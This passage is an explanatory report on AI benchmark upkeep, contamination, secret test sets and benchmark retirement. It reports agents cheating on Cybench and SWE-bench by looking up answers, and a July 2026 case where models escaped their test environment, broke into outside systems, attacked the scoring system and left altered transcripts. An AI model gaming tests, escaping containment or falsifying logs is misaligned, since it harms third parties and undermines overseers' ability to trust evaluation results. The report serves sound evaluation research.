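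Tests of agents have more parts that can fail. Users told Arcadia Impact about badly configured tools and reward hacking that went undetected. CAISI found cheating in its own logs from two capability tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models searched the internet for the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software, they looked up later versions of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI counted successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs. These shares are small, but Cybench has only 40 tasks, so one false success adds 2.5 percentage points to a run's score.

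Refusals distort the score in the opposite direction, because an agent that declines to attack a practice server gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the Inspect Evals version of Cybench to show how to build a scanner for refusals. Such a scanner works only if the log contains enough information. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), the most common obstacle is a log that lacks the instructions, actions or outcomes.

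Data can also be faulty or disappear. Users complained to Arcadia Impact about data quality, citing SWE-bench. In MLE-Bench, a capability test built from 75 machine learning competitions, the data for one competition became unavailable, so the maintainers changed the code in February 2026 to skip it. A week later they raised the time limit for each item to six minutes.

Repairs like these can change a model's score, so the maintainers give every task a version such as 3-A. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, they raise the number when a change could affect results and the letter when it affects how users run the task. MLE-Bench went from 3-A to 4-B when the maintainers lengthened its time limit. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses this change to warn against comparing scores across versions, with made-up scores of 0.909 for GPT-4o on version 3 and 0.955 for GPT-5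 on version 4. The longer time limit could explain some or all of the gain, which is also small enough to be noise. To compare the models fairly, the user has to run the older model on the new version or the newer model on the old one, and pay for the extra run.

To try to make faults visible early, the maintainers advise contributors to pin each dataset to an exact version and to let a program crash when something unexpected happens, so that it doesn't continue with bad data. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, automatic tests run on code changes, and slower ones run every night. An agent can write a repair for a failed test and submit it for human review. Many repairs are small. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* gives the example of a fix to how StrongREJECT, a safety test, selects its judge model.

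### Why Inspect Evals became a register

The maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026, when the collection had more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks. They explain in *About the Register* that two conflicts had made the old arrangement unsustainable.

One trade-off was between stability and ease of use. A test gives steadier results if its maintainer specifies the exact version of every library it needs. But if one test needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, a user can't install both tests in the same package. Giving each test its own isolated environment solves this problem but makes more work for users and contributors.

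The other trade-off was between quality and accessibility. Users want tests they can trust, and the maintainers saw no easy way to provide them without thorough checks. But the checks discouraged contributors and took up more time as submissions increased.

The maintainers modeled the register on other software projects that had outgrown a single collection. To list a test, an author submits a short file that identifies a public repository and one exact version of its code. Inspect Evals requires the code to be installable in a standard way, list Inspect among the software it needs, and mark each task in Inspect's format. The maintainers' explanation of the register adds a fourth technical requirement, that the version of any outside data be fixed, but the submission guide doesn't list it.

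Automatic checks then confirm that the file is complete, the repository and version exist, and no other entry uses the same names. For a new entry or a major change, Anthropic's Claude reviews the code, checks that the description is accurate, and looks for security risks such as code that steals passwords or secretly mines cryptocurrency. Its check of whether a test can run is quite weak, because the code only has to import Inspect and build a task with a dataset and a scorer. A test could pass this check and still crash halfway through or mark correct answers wrong. The older standards for validity and scoring are now only advice.

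The existing evaluations stayed in the main package, and after the register opened, the maintainers still welcomed repairs to them from anyone. By 25 September, the release date of UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), only approved contributors could submit repairs, and this limit remained in the Generality Labs release of 23 November. The maintainers don't give a reason, but the work of reviewing repairs seems a likely one, since coding agents have made them easy to write while a maintainer still has to work out whether each one changes the scores.

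### Leaving repairs to authors

With the register, authors no longer have to wait for a full quality review, and a library that one author needs can't break another author's test. Users who follow the instructions all get the same version of the author's code.

However, the register holds only that code constant. Model services, judge models and websites can still change, and so can any library whose version the author didn't specify. The three technical requirements don't oblige authors to specify exact library versions, and failing to do so caused the faults in four of the six faulty repositories in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*.

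When a registered test breaks, its author is supposed to repair it, but a doctoral student who built a test may have taken a job elsewhere by then. Although someone else could copy the code and fix it, the submission guide has no procedure for taking over an abandoned entry, and maintainers can't override the check that blocks duplicate names. The volunteer would have to get the original entry redirected or list the repaired test under a new name.

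Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that central upkeep also carries a risk, because an error in a widely used collection spreads to everyone who relies on it. For instance, an AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact said that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. A registered test stays in one author's repository, so a mistake in it will probably reach fewer people, as will the repair.

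Researchers who want to try a new test are probably better off using the register than searching for unmaintained code on their own. An institute that tests models before release benefits less, because it has to repeat the checks that the maintainers used to require. Some users were already repeating checks in September 2025, when staff at AISI and CAISI gave Arcadia Impact feedback on the old collection. Arcadia Impact, which was short of staff, concluded that people were duplicating one another's work because they distrusted the implementations.

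The maintainers plan to show which quality standards each registered test meets, and they are considering minimum standards for entry. Either change would help users choose a test, but somebody would still have to run the test again to find faults that appear after listing.

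## How test questions are kept secret and fresh

Even a test that runs perfectly can give misleading scores if a model has been trained on its questions, a problem called contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that once questions are published, people copy them into code repositories, forums and new datasets, and a developer that gathers training data from the web can hardly avoid every copy. Keeping the questions secret makes a test useful for longer but harder for outsiders to check.

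### Why a published test wears out

Web crawlers collect a benchmark's files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), fine-tuning datasets may contain close imitations of those questions, and some developers deliberately train on test items to rank higher on a leaderboard.

Training on test questions can raise a model's scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small open model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on a mixture that included six capability benchmarks, each repeated three times. On those benchmarks, the clean copy averaged 42.5% and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. Comparable measurements for safety tests are scarce.

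Outsiders can't rule out contamination in a model whose training data is secret, so they have to take the developer's word that there was none. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of French and English models that were deliberately trained on test sets and matched the scores of leading models. It stresses that this doesn't show that the other developers cheated.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list other ways to beat a test. A developer can tune a product to some known feature of the questions, such as their length. It can also run the test again and again, which works even if the questions are hidden. Suppose 100 versions of a model are equally good and would each get half of all possible questions right. On a test of 100 questions, luck gives each score a standard error of 5 points. The best of 100 independent scores is typically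 about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so a developer that reports only its best run gets 62% or 63%. Real versions of a model resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller, but the temptation exists. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous replies, and published only the strongest, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

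A developer that gets hold of the judge model can raise its score even further. Suppose the judge misses one harmful reply in ten. If the developer installs the same judge as a filter, the product blocks the nine replies the judge flags and releases the tenth. The judge misses that reply again in the test, so the product gets a perfect score while still giving harmful answers.

### How BenchRisk scores longevity

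McGregor and colleagues turned their list into a rating called BenchRisk, which estimates how well a benchmark guards against misleading the people who rely on it. They reviewed 26 benchmarks and recorded 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 mitigations. Each failure belongs to one of five dimensions, including longevity, which covers how benchmarks degrade over time.

Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. The team gives each failure a severity *s* between 0 and 1 and assumes at first that it is certain to happen, so the likelihood *l* is 1. A mitigation that cuts severity by a fraction *a* and likelihood by a fraction *b* earns the amount of risk it removes:

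credit = *s* × *l* − *s*(1 − *a*) × *l*(1 − *b*).

For example, the team rates the severity of unlimited reruns at 0.8. AILuminate's operators don't offer official tests on demand, which the team estimates lowers the likelihood from 1.0 to 0.3 without changing the severity. The credit is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56, which the paper rounds to 0.6. WinoGrande, a public language test without this restriction, gets no credit. Each further mitigation applies to the remaining risk, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. The team then converts the total for each dimension to a scale on which 100 means that the benchmark has removed all the known risk.

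| Longevity score | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| 75 | AILuminate |
| 52 | ARC-AGI-Private |
| 21–28 | BIG-Bench and two harder versions of it, AILuminate's v0.5 draft |
| 6–11 | Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU, ToxiGen, ARC-AGI-Public, BOLD, Wordcraft, HumanEval |
| 4–5 | GPQA, HellaSwag, GSM8K, DecodingTrust (toxicity), Anthropic Red Team, WinoGrande, AIR-Bench |
| 0 | BBQ, TruthfulQA, ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, DecodingTrust (privacy), RealToxicityPrompts |

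McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the goals of academic authors, who publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. Accessible data earns a benchmark credit on BetterBench but counts as a risk to longevity on BenchRisk. GPQA, which did well on BetterBench, gets only 5 for longevity on BenchRisk.

The scores are expert judgements, which can differ. When five of the co-authors rated BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.53, usually considered moderate agreement.

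AILuminate's first place warrants more caution. Six of BenchRisk's 11 authors, including McGregor, also co-wrote AILuminate. BenchRisk's list of failures began as problems that MLCommons' working group found in its own v0.5 draft, and AILuminate was the second benchmark on which the team tried the list. The list is therefore likely to reward fixes that AILuminate's designers had already thought of, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards the early benchmarks. Insiders also answered the questionnaire for AILuminate. The version that Ghosh and colleagues published is signed "Peter and Kurt", presumably Peter Mattson and Kurt Bollacker of the working group. For most other benchmarks, the raters had only public documents, which tends to lower a score.

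AILuminate's lead over ARC-AGI-Private may therefore mean little. The gap between these two and the other 24 is harder to dismiss, because both keep their official questions private. It is still unclear whether a benchmark with a high score will stay useful for longer. McGregor and colleagues could compare only seven benchmarks, and test scores rose most slowly on ARC-AGI-Private, but they considered the sample far too small for a conclusion. Even so, after about 10,000 scored runs in competitions over four years, ARC-AGI-Private's creators suspected that entrants had overfitted to its hidden puzzles.

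### AILuminate's hidden prompts and judge

AILuminate's practice and official sets are random draws from the same pool of prompts, so if a product does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. (FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned, has a holdout set for a similar check.) MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set for anyone to use and supplies the rest on request.

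MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test before it includes their systems in its public results, according to MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes four kinds of test:

- The demo uses the public tenth of the practice prompts and an open judge model.
- The offline practice test uses the full practice set, also with an open judge.
- The online practice test uses the private judge, but the developer can't publish the result under the MLCommons name.
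- The official test uses the hidden prompts and the private judge. Developers receive only a grade report, with no record of individual prompts.

The private judge is a group of models. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on replies that three people had each labelled, and others are general-purpose models given detailed instructions. MLCommons keeps the choice of models, the training data and the rule for combining their verdicts secret. Even its paying members can't see the training data.

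The practice tests may have a weakness because they show developers how the judge classified each prompt. A developer could collect enough verdicts from the online version to train an imitation of the judge and use it as a filter. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, and the rules in Ghosh and colleagues' paper discourage it. MLCommons can exclude a developer that raises its score without making its product correspondingly safer, and breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. The rules also forbid developers to advertise a result for a product whose safety features differ from those of the one tested. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations by developers.

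### What outsiders lose

Keeping the judge secret probably limits outside scrutiny more than keeping the prompts secret does. Ghosh and colleagues believe that errors by the judge are the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. They designed it to let as few harmful replies through as possible, so it often marks harmless replies as violations. The resulting range of error can cover more than one grade. They argue that the judge makes the same kind of mistake on the reference system, which cancels out much of the effect. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without the judge and the replies. A company with a bad grade can't inspect the replies that caused it either, although it can ask MLCommons to look into a large gap between its practice and official grades.

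HELM publishes its prompts, the models' replies and the scoring code. This lets anyone see, for example, that HELM Safety leaves out HarmBench's jailbreaks, but developers can also train their models on everything HELM publishes.

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, and the design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board does this with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. AILuminate comes fairly close, since MLCommons publishes its hazard definitions, its grading formula and a sample of prompts. The compromise doesn't solve the problem of the judge, which counts as content and so would stay private. An independent auditor could measure the judge's error rate under a confidentiality agreement and publish the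 figure.

One argument for secrecy comes from economics. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer hides how much each part of a job will count towards a reward. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort across all the parts. By analogy, a developer that doesn't know which questions will appear has to make its AI model safer in general. Openness can work better, however, if developers would use the information to fix real faults.

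Supporters of full openness object that any hidden part favours people with privileged access. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers. Truong and colleagues warn that its tests and its training data may share patterns, which would help its customers even if no question leaked. Outsiders can't check this because the tests are hidden. The alternative is to publish everything and keep adding new questions, but someone has to keep paying for them.

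### When prompts pass through a developer's servers

MLCommons can hide its prompts from the public, but to test a model on a company's servers, it has to send the prompts there. MLCommons warns that if the company records them, they can accidentally end up in later training data. Truong and colleagues point out that students who sit the SAT remember only some of the questions, whereas an AI company receives the full text of every prompt.

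Safety tests send thousands of requests for bombs and poisons, which can look like abuse to a developer's security systems. MLCommons (2026) explains that it has agreements with developers so that these systems don't block the test. Such an agreement could also make the test traffic easy to recognise, and a dishonest developer could then save the prompts or send them to a more cautious version of its model. Nothing indicates that any company has done so, but an outsider would have trouble finding out.

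Evaluators usually protect test questions with a contract and the developer's promise not to log the prompts. Scale AI also excludes models whose developers may already have seen the questions. This makes the ranking less likely to include scores inflated by earlier exposure, but it can leave out a company's later models, which are often the ones readers most want to compare.

A trusted third party can avoid the problem if it holds both the questions and the product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software this way. Companies submit their algorithms, and the institute runs them on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. But leading AI developers are reluctant to hand over their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who has the weights has a copy of the model.

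In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that hid the test prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts the data in its memory. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the partners ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a selection of private AILuminate prompts, using an NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud and software from the nonprofit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute also supplied private prompts.

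This improves on a promise not to look, but the evaluators still had to trust the chip's security, and the trial involved only one small model. AILuminate grades complete products, so a developer would also have to put its filters and other safeguards inside the enclave to get a comparable result. The prompts also stay hidden from the public, so the enclave doesn't help independent researchers reproduce the score.

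### Marker strings and fresh questions

An author can put a canary, a unique string of characters, in every file of a test. Honest developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on those files. Canaries take little effort to add and leave the test open to other researchers, but they fail when somebody copies or rewords a question and leaves out the string. According to AILuminate's questionnaire, version 1.0 had no canaries and nobody routinely searched the internet for leaked prompts.

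The operators instead added new prompts from time to time and compared results on the new and old ones. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1% of the old prompts and 3% of the new ones. If models with no exposure to either set score the same on both, the old prompts have probably leaked. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can move into the official set.

In April 2026, MLCommons announced a more systematic plan. It intends to replace prompts when their measured performance declines, using item response theory, a statistical method from school and medical exams. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model passes an item is

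*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The item's information, which measures how much it helps to pin down θ, is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability has a *P* of 0.5 and an information value of 0.25. For a model four units better, *P* is 0.98 and the information is about 0.018, or a fourteenth as much. An operator can use this to find worn-out prompts, but not to learn whether models have become safer or have memorised them.

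Whenever prompts are added or removed, MLCommons plans to recalculate how well the set covers each hazard and order new prompts to fill any gaps. These will come from a wider group than the three original suppliers, including MLCommons staff, hired specialists, members of the public and volunteers from member organisations. The wider group should make the prompts more varied, but more people will know some of the questions, and some volunteers may work for companies whose products are being tested. MLCommons plans to check contributors' qualifications and record who wrote each prompt, but it hasn't explained how it would avoid testing a company's model with prompts written by that company's employees.

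### Leaks that a hidden test doesn't stop

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that hiding the questions prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, in which the questions themselves get into the training data. A model can also

- learn the public documents that an author used to write the questions;
- learn how an event turned out, when the test asks for a prediction;
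- get used to the pattern of the questions, so that it handles new ones without the intended ability;
- find the answers while it takes the test.

The most likely problem for a test like AILuminate seems to be that models learn the patterns in its questions. A model trained on thousands of practice prompts may refuse hidden prompts in the same style but still answer a real user who words the request differently. Comparing practice and official grades might not reveal this, because both sets of prompts come from the same pool. Angulo and colleagues suggest rewording the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the score and publishing how much it changes.

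Finding the answers during a test is mainly a problem with agents, as CAISI learned when it found cheating in its own logs. Angulo and colleagues describe a more serious case from July 2026, in which models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Their operator had deliberately relaxed the safety settings. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the models were attacking the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so a log from inside the environment may not be enough to establish what happened.

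An author who has kept a test secret therefore can't guarantee that a particular run was free of contamination. Angulo and colleagues want whoever publishes a score to report on all five kinds of contamination, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Of the 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations they examined, 5% fully described their controls against direct leaks and none covered all five kinds. The 5% is rough, because the two people who classified the documents agreed on the rating for direct leaks only 69% of the time.

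## How tests are revised, replaced and retired

Secret prompts and fresh questions make a test last longer, but most tests eventually stop being useful. Somebody then has to decide whether to repair, replace or drop the test. A leaderboard's operator can close it, but a developer that no longer trusts a public test can only stop reporting its scores and ask others to do the same.

A test may be revised, replaced or retired because its questions contain errors, leak into training data or become too easy, or because the threat changes. A test can also end because it costs too much or loses its maintainer. Most of the well-documented decisions concern capability tests, some of which developers also use to judge how dangerous a model might be.

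### Faulty and leaked questions

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a capability test with 500 programming problems. OpenAI had published the test 18 months earlier, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version to remove bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites errors and contamination as the reasons for the decision.

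OpenAI checked for errors in 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the automatic checks required details missing from the problem description, such as a function name, and so rejected correct solutions. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the test. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and leading models had already reached 80.9%.

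To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. The three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each reproduced the official solution or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for hints. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

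Other users got no warning, because OpenAI had already stopped reporting the scores when it made the announcement. It recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents, supervised by a researcher, identified 200 broken tasks and human engineers identified 249. The top model passed 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count, so it must have passed at least 56 that the agents had marked as broken. Some of the broken tasks accept incomplete solutions, and a model might pass others by guessing or remembering details that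 the instructions leave out.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, audits the whole set and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author reported this to the test's code repository and got no reply.

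Both tests remain in circulation despite OpenAI's decisions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, still lists the older test on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, with the label "Flawed". It runs the 484 problems it has been able to validate on its own systems. This seems better than removing the test without comment, since readers can still look up old results and see that there is a problem with them.

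A scoring error is easier to repair if the questions are sound. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models by capability, was rejecting correct answers to a mathematics test because of their format. Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

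### Tests that become too easy

Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the original tests had become overused and too easy. The new tests produced a very different ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. In a discussion called *Archive of the last leaderboard*, a user who relied on the old results complained that they had disappeared. A maintainer replied that their location was in both the announcement and the documentation.

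METR has revised its tests more gradually. It measures how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. METR calls this the agent's time horizon. The time horizon measures capability, but METR prioritizes models whose results will help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It generally removed or changed tasks because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest.

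The larger set didn't help for long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described it as nearly saturated. METR then estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

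With so few hard tasks, the results also depended more on the statistical methods used. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected those for older models less. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

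METR published its next update more than six months later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. METR therefore still needs people to invent new tests, although AI agents can now help find faults in existing ones.

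Anthropic provided the clearest safety example in February 2026, when it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost 100% of the hacking challenges in Cybench with 30 attempts at each. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, quotes the company's conclusion that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in this area. Anthropic stated this in the model's release document, so outside users had no notice. It also didn't retire Cybench, which other organisations can still run.

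Saturation is more worrying on a hacking test than on a test like SimpleSafetyTests, where a model that refuses all 100 dangerous requests has met a minimum standard. Once a model solves every hacking challenge, its developer can no longer cite the test as evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and the developer needs a harder test or another kind of evidence.

### Changed threats

A test can also lose its purpose because its users redefine the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes how Anthropic changed its definition of the threat from new biological and chemical weapons in 2026. The definition used to cover models that could significantly help people make such weapons, but now covers only those that could stand in for scarce, world-class experts. Mowshowitz objects that the new definition is harder to meet and therefore weakens the company's safety policy. He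 also points out that Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the document released with the model.

There is no sign that Anthropic dropped a test as a result. But a test of whether a model can help an ordinary chemist would now count for less in the company's decision, even if its questions stayed the same. Readers comparing results from before and after the change need to know about it as much as they would need to know about new questions.

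The threat can also change because people start using chatbots differently. In the questionnaire that Ghosh and colleagues published, AILuminate's operators say they update the tests when this happens.

### Closures for lack of money or staff

Operators that openly end a test because of its cost are harder to find. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, announced that it would archive its leaderboards at the end of April 2025 and later moved the date to mid-May. It planned to keep past results online but accept no new submissions. The notice gave users some time to prepare but did not include a reason.

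Hugging Face closed the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. The company's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as archived after testing more than 11,000 models. In a post on the company's site, burtenshaw directed readers to leaderboards run by other groups and said that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. This suggests that the burden of running the leaderboard contributed to its closure, but burtenshaw didn't say so directly or mention any fault in the tests. One user replied that Hugging Face should have changed the questions every few months and perhaps charged for testing large models.

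HELM also lost its dedicated maintainers, but Stanford told users. When an author stops answering fault reports, as may have happened with SWE-Bench Pro, users can't tell whether a fix is coming. The same could happen with tests in the Inspect Evals register.

### AILuminate's rules for old versions

MLCommons has more control over old results because it owns the AILuminate name. Under the rules Ghosh and colleagues set out, a company that publishes a grade must state which version of the benchmark it used. If MLCommons has withdrawn that version, the company must prominently declare the result "obsolete" and warn readers not to use it to assess safety or make decisions. Companies may still run an old version for internal development. Researchers may publish new results from an old version only if they also report results from the newest one.

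An advertised product must have the same weights, system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and safety features as the tested one. A company that adds a new system prompt to a graded chatbot must present the changed chatbot as untested. If a company breaks this rule, MLCommons can restrict the use of its trademarks or publicly correct the claim, and even an accidental breach can lead to a permanent ban of the system.

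These rules address a weakness of public tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where nobody can stop a developer from quoting an old score. However, a new version of AILuminate can make many companies' grades obsolete at once. A company that expects a worse grade on the new version then has a reason not to apply, which would leave buyers with no current grade for its product.

### How dropping a test can reverse a ranking

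The choice of which tests to retire can also decide which model comes first. Take two models and a suite that gives three tests equal weight:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average of all three | Average without test 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 99 | 90 | 50 | **79.7** | 70.0 |
| Model B | 90 | 85 | 62 | 79.0 | **73.5** |

Model A leads by 0.7 points when all three tests count. If the operator decides test 1 has become too easy and drops it, B leads by 3.5 points, although neither model has changed. Test 1 gave A a nine-point advantage, which offset most of its poor result on test 3.

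Whether the operator should drop test 1 depends on what it measures. If it is a quiz that both models answer mostly correctly, the difference between 90 and 99 may be unimportant. If it is a test of dangerous requests, B gives ten harmful answers in every 100 and A gives one, which is a large difference between two products even though both scores are high.

An operator can make its decision to remove a test more credible by setting the rule before it sees how the removal would affect the ranking. For instance, it could agree to drop a test once the ten best models all score above 98. It should also publish the averages with and without the test for at least one release, so that readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the suite.

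### Keeping one scale when the tests change

An average is a poor way to follow progress over several years, because a harder set of tests makes every new model look worse. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many capability benchmarks, is designed to avoid this. It uses the same kind of curve that MLCommons plans to apply to single prompts, but applies it to whole benchmarks. The expected score is

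score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is again the steepness of the curve. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. A model that takes only hard tests can therefore get a high value of *C* despite modest scores.

Here is an invented example in which *a* is 1 for both tests and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

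| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 73% | 3 |

P's capability is 1 on the old test and Q's is 2. Q gets half of the new test right, so the new test's difficulty must equal Q's capability of 2. P's score of 27% on the new test fits this. R scores 73% on the new test, so its capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. R would probably have got about 95% on the old test, so the operator can compare R with P without running the old test again.

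The method works only because P and Q took both tests. Suppose P had taken only the old test and R only the new one. Both would have 73%, and nobody could tell whether R was a better model or the new test was easier. In the formula, adding any number to both R's capability and the new test's difficulty leaves *C* − *D* unchanged, so every such pair of values fits equally well. Two models that have taken both tests are just enough to work out a new test's difficulty and steepness, and more are needed to check that the curve fits.

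These linking models, which take both tests, must not have memorised the old one. If they have, their capability is overestimated, so the new test looks too hard and models that take only the new test look too capable. The linking models must also remain available. In January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

METR can also connect its versions through human completion times, which it has for every task. A two-hour task should mean the same thing in any version, but with the new tasks, the horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time of the leading models' horizon from 2023 onwards also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its long-term chart combines old estimates for the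 earliest models with new estimates for later ones.

METR had also switched its testing software from its own system to Inspect. To separate the effect of the switch from that of the change of tasks, it ran the old tasks on five models in both systems. Two of the models did significantly better in the old system, but the effect on the estimates was fairly small. The estimates changed mainly because of the tasks and chance.

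Human completion time is also not a perfectly even measure of how hard tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends checking this relationship again as METR adds longer tasks.

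Linking is harder for safety suites. The Epoch formula gives each model a single capability score, which is reasonable when the same models tend to do well on most tests. Scores on different safety tests often don't correlate. A model that resists jailbreaks, for example, may still repeat stereotypes. Linking two versions of a test for the same hazard would make more sense than putting a whole suite on one scale.

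AILuminate's reference system provides a simpler link between old and new prompts. A product's grade depends on the ratio of its rate of bad replies to the reference system's. If MLCommons runs the same reference system on a harder set of prompts, both rates will probably rise. For example, if the product and the reference both break the rules on 2% of the old prompts and 4% of the new ones, the ratio stays at 1. But if the new prompts contain a trick that mainly fools the older reference system, the product's grade will improve without any gain in safety.

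### Whether to keep a saturated safety test

A test that a program already passes is still useful because it can show whether a later change has broken something. OpenAI describes how SWE-bench checks repairs with such regression tests, which pass before the repair and should still pass afterwards. An easy safety test can likewise show that a chatbot retrained to be more helpful has started to answer questions about bombs.

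A saturated safety test is more useful than a saturated capability test. Yu and colleagues point out that a capability test measures how well a model performs, while a safety test assesses its potential to cause harm. A developer learns little from confirming that a new model can still do school arithmetic, but needs to know whether the model still refuses to help with a murder, even if every earlier version refused.

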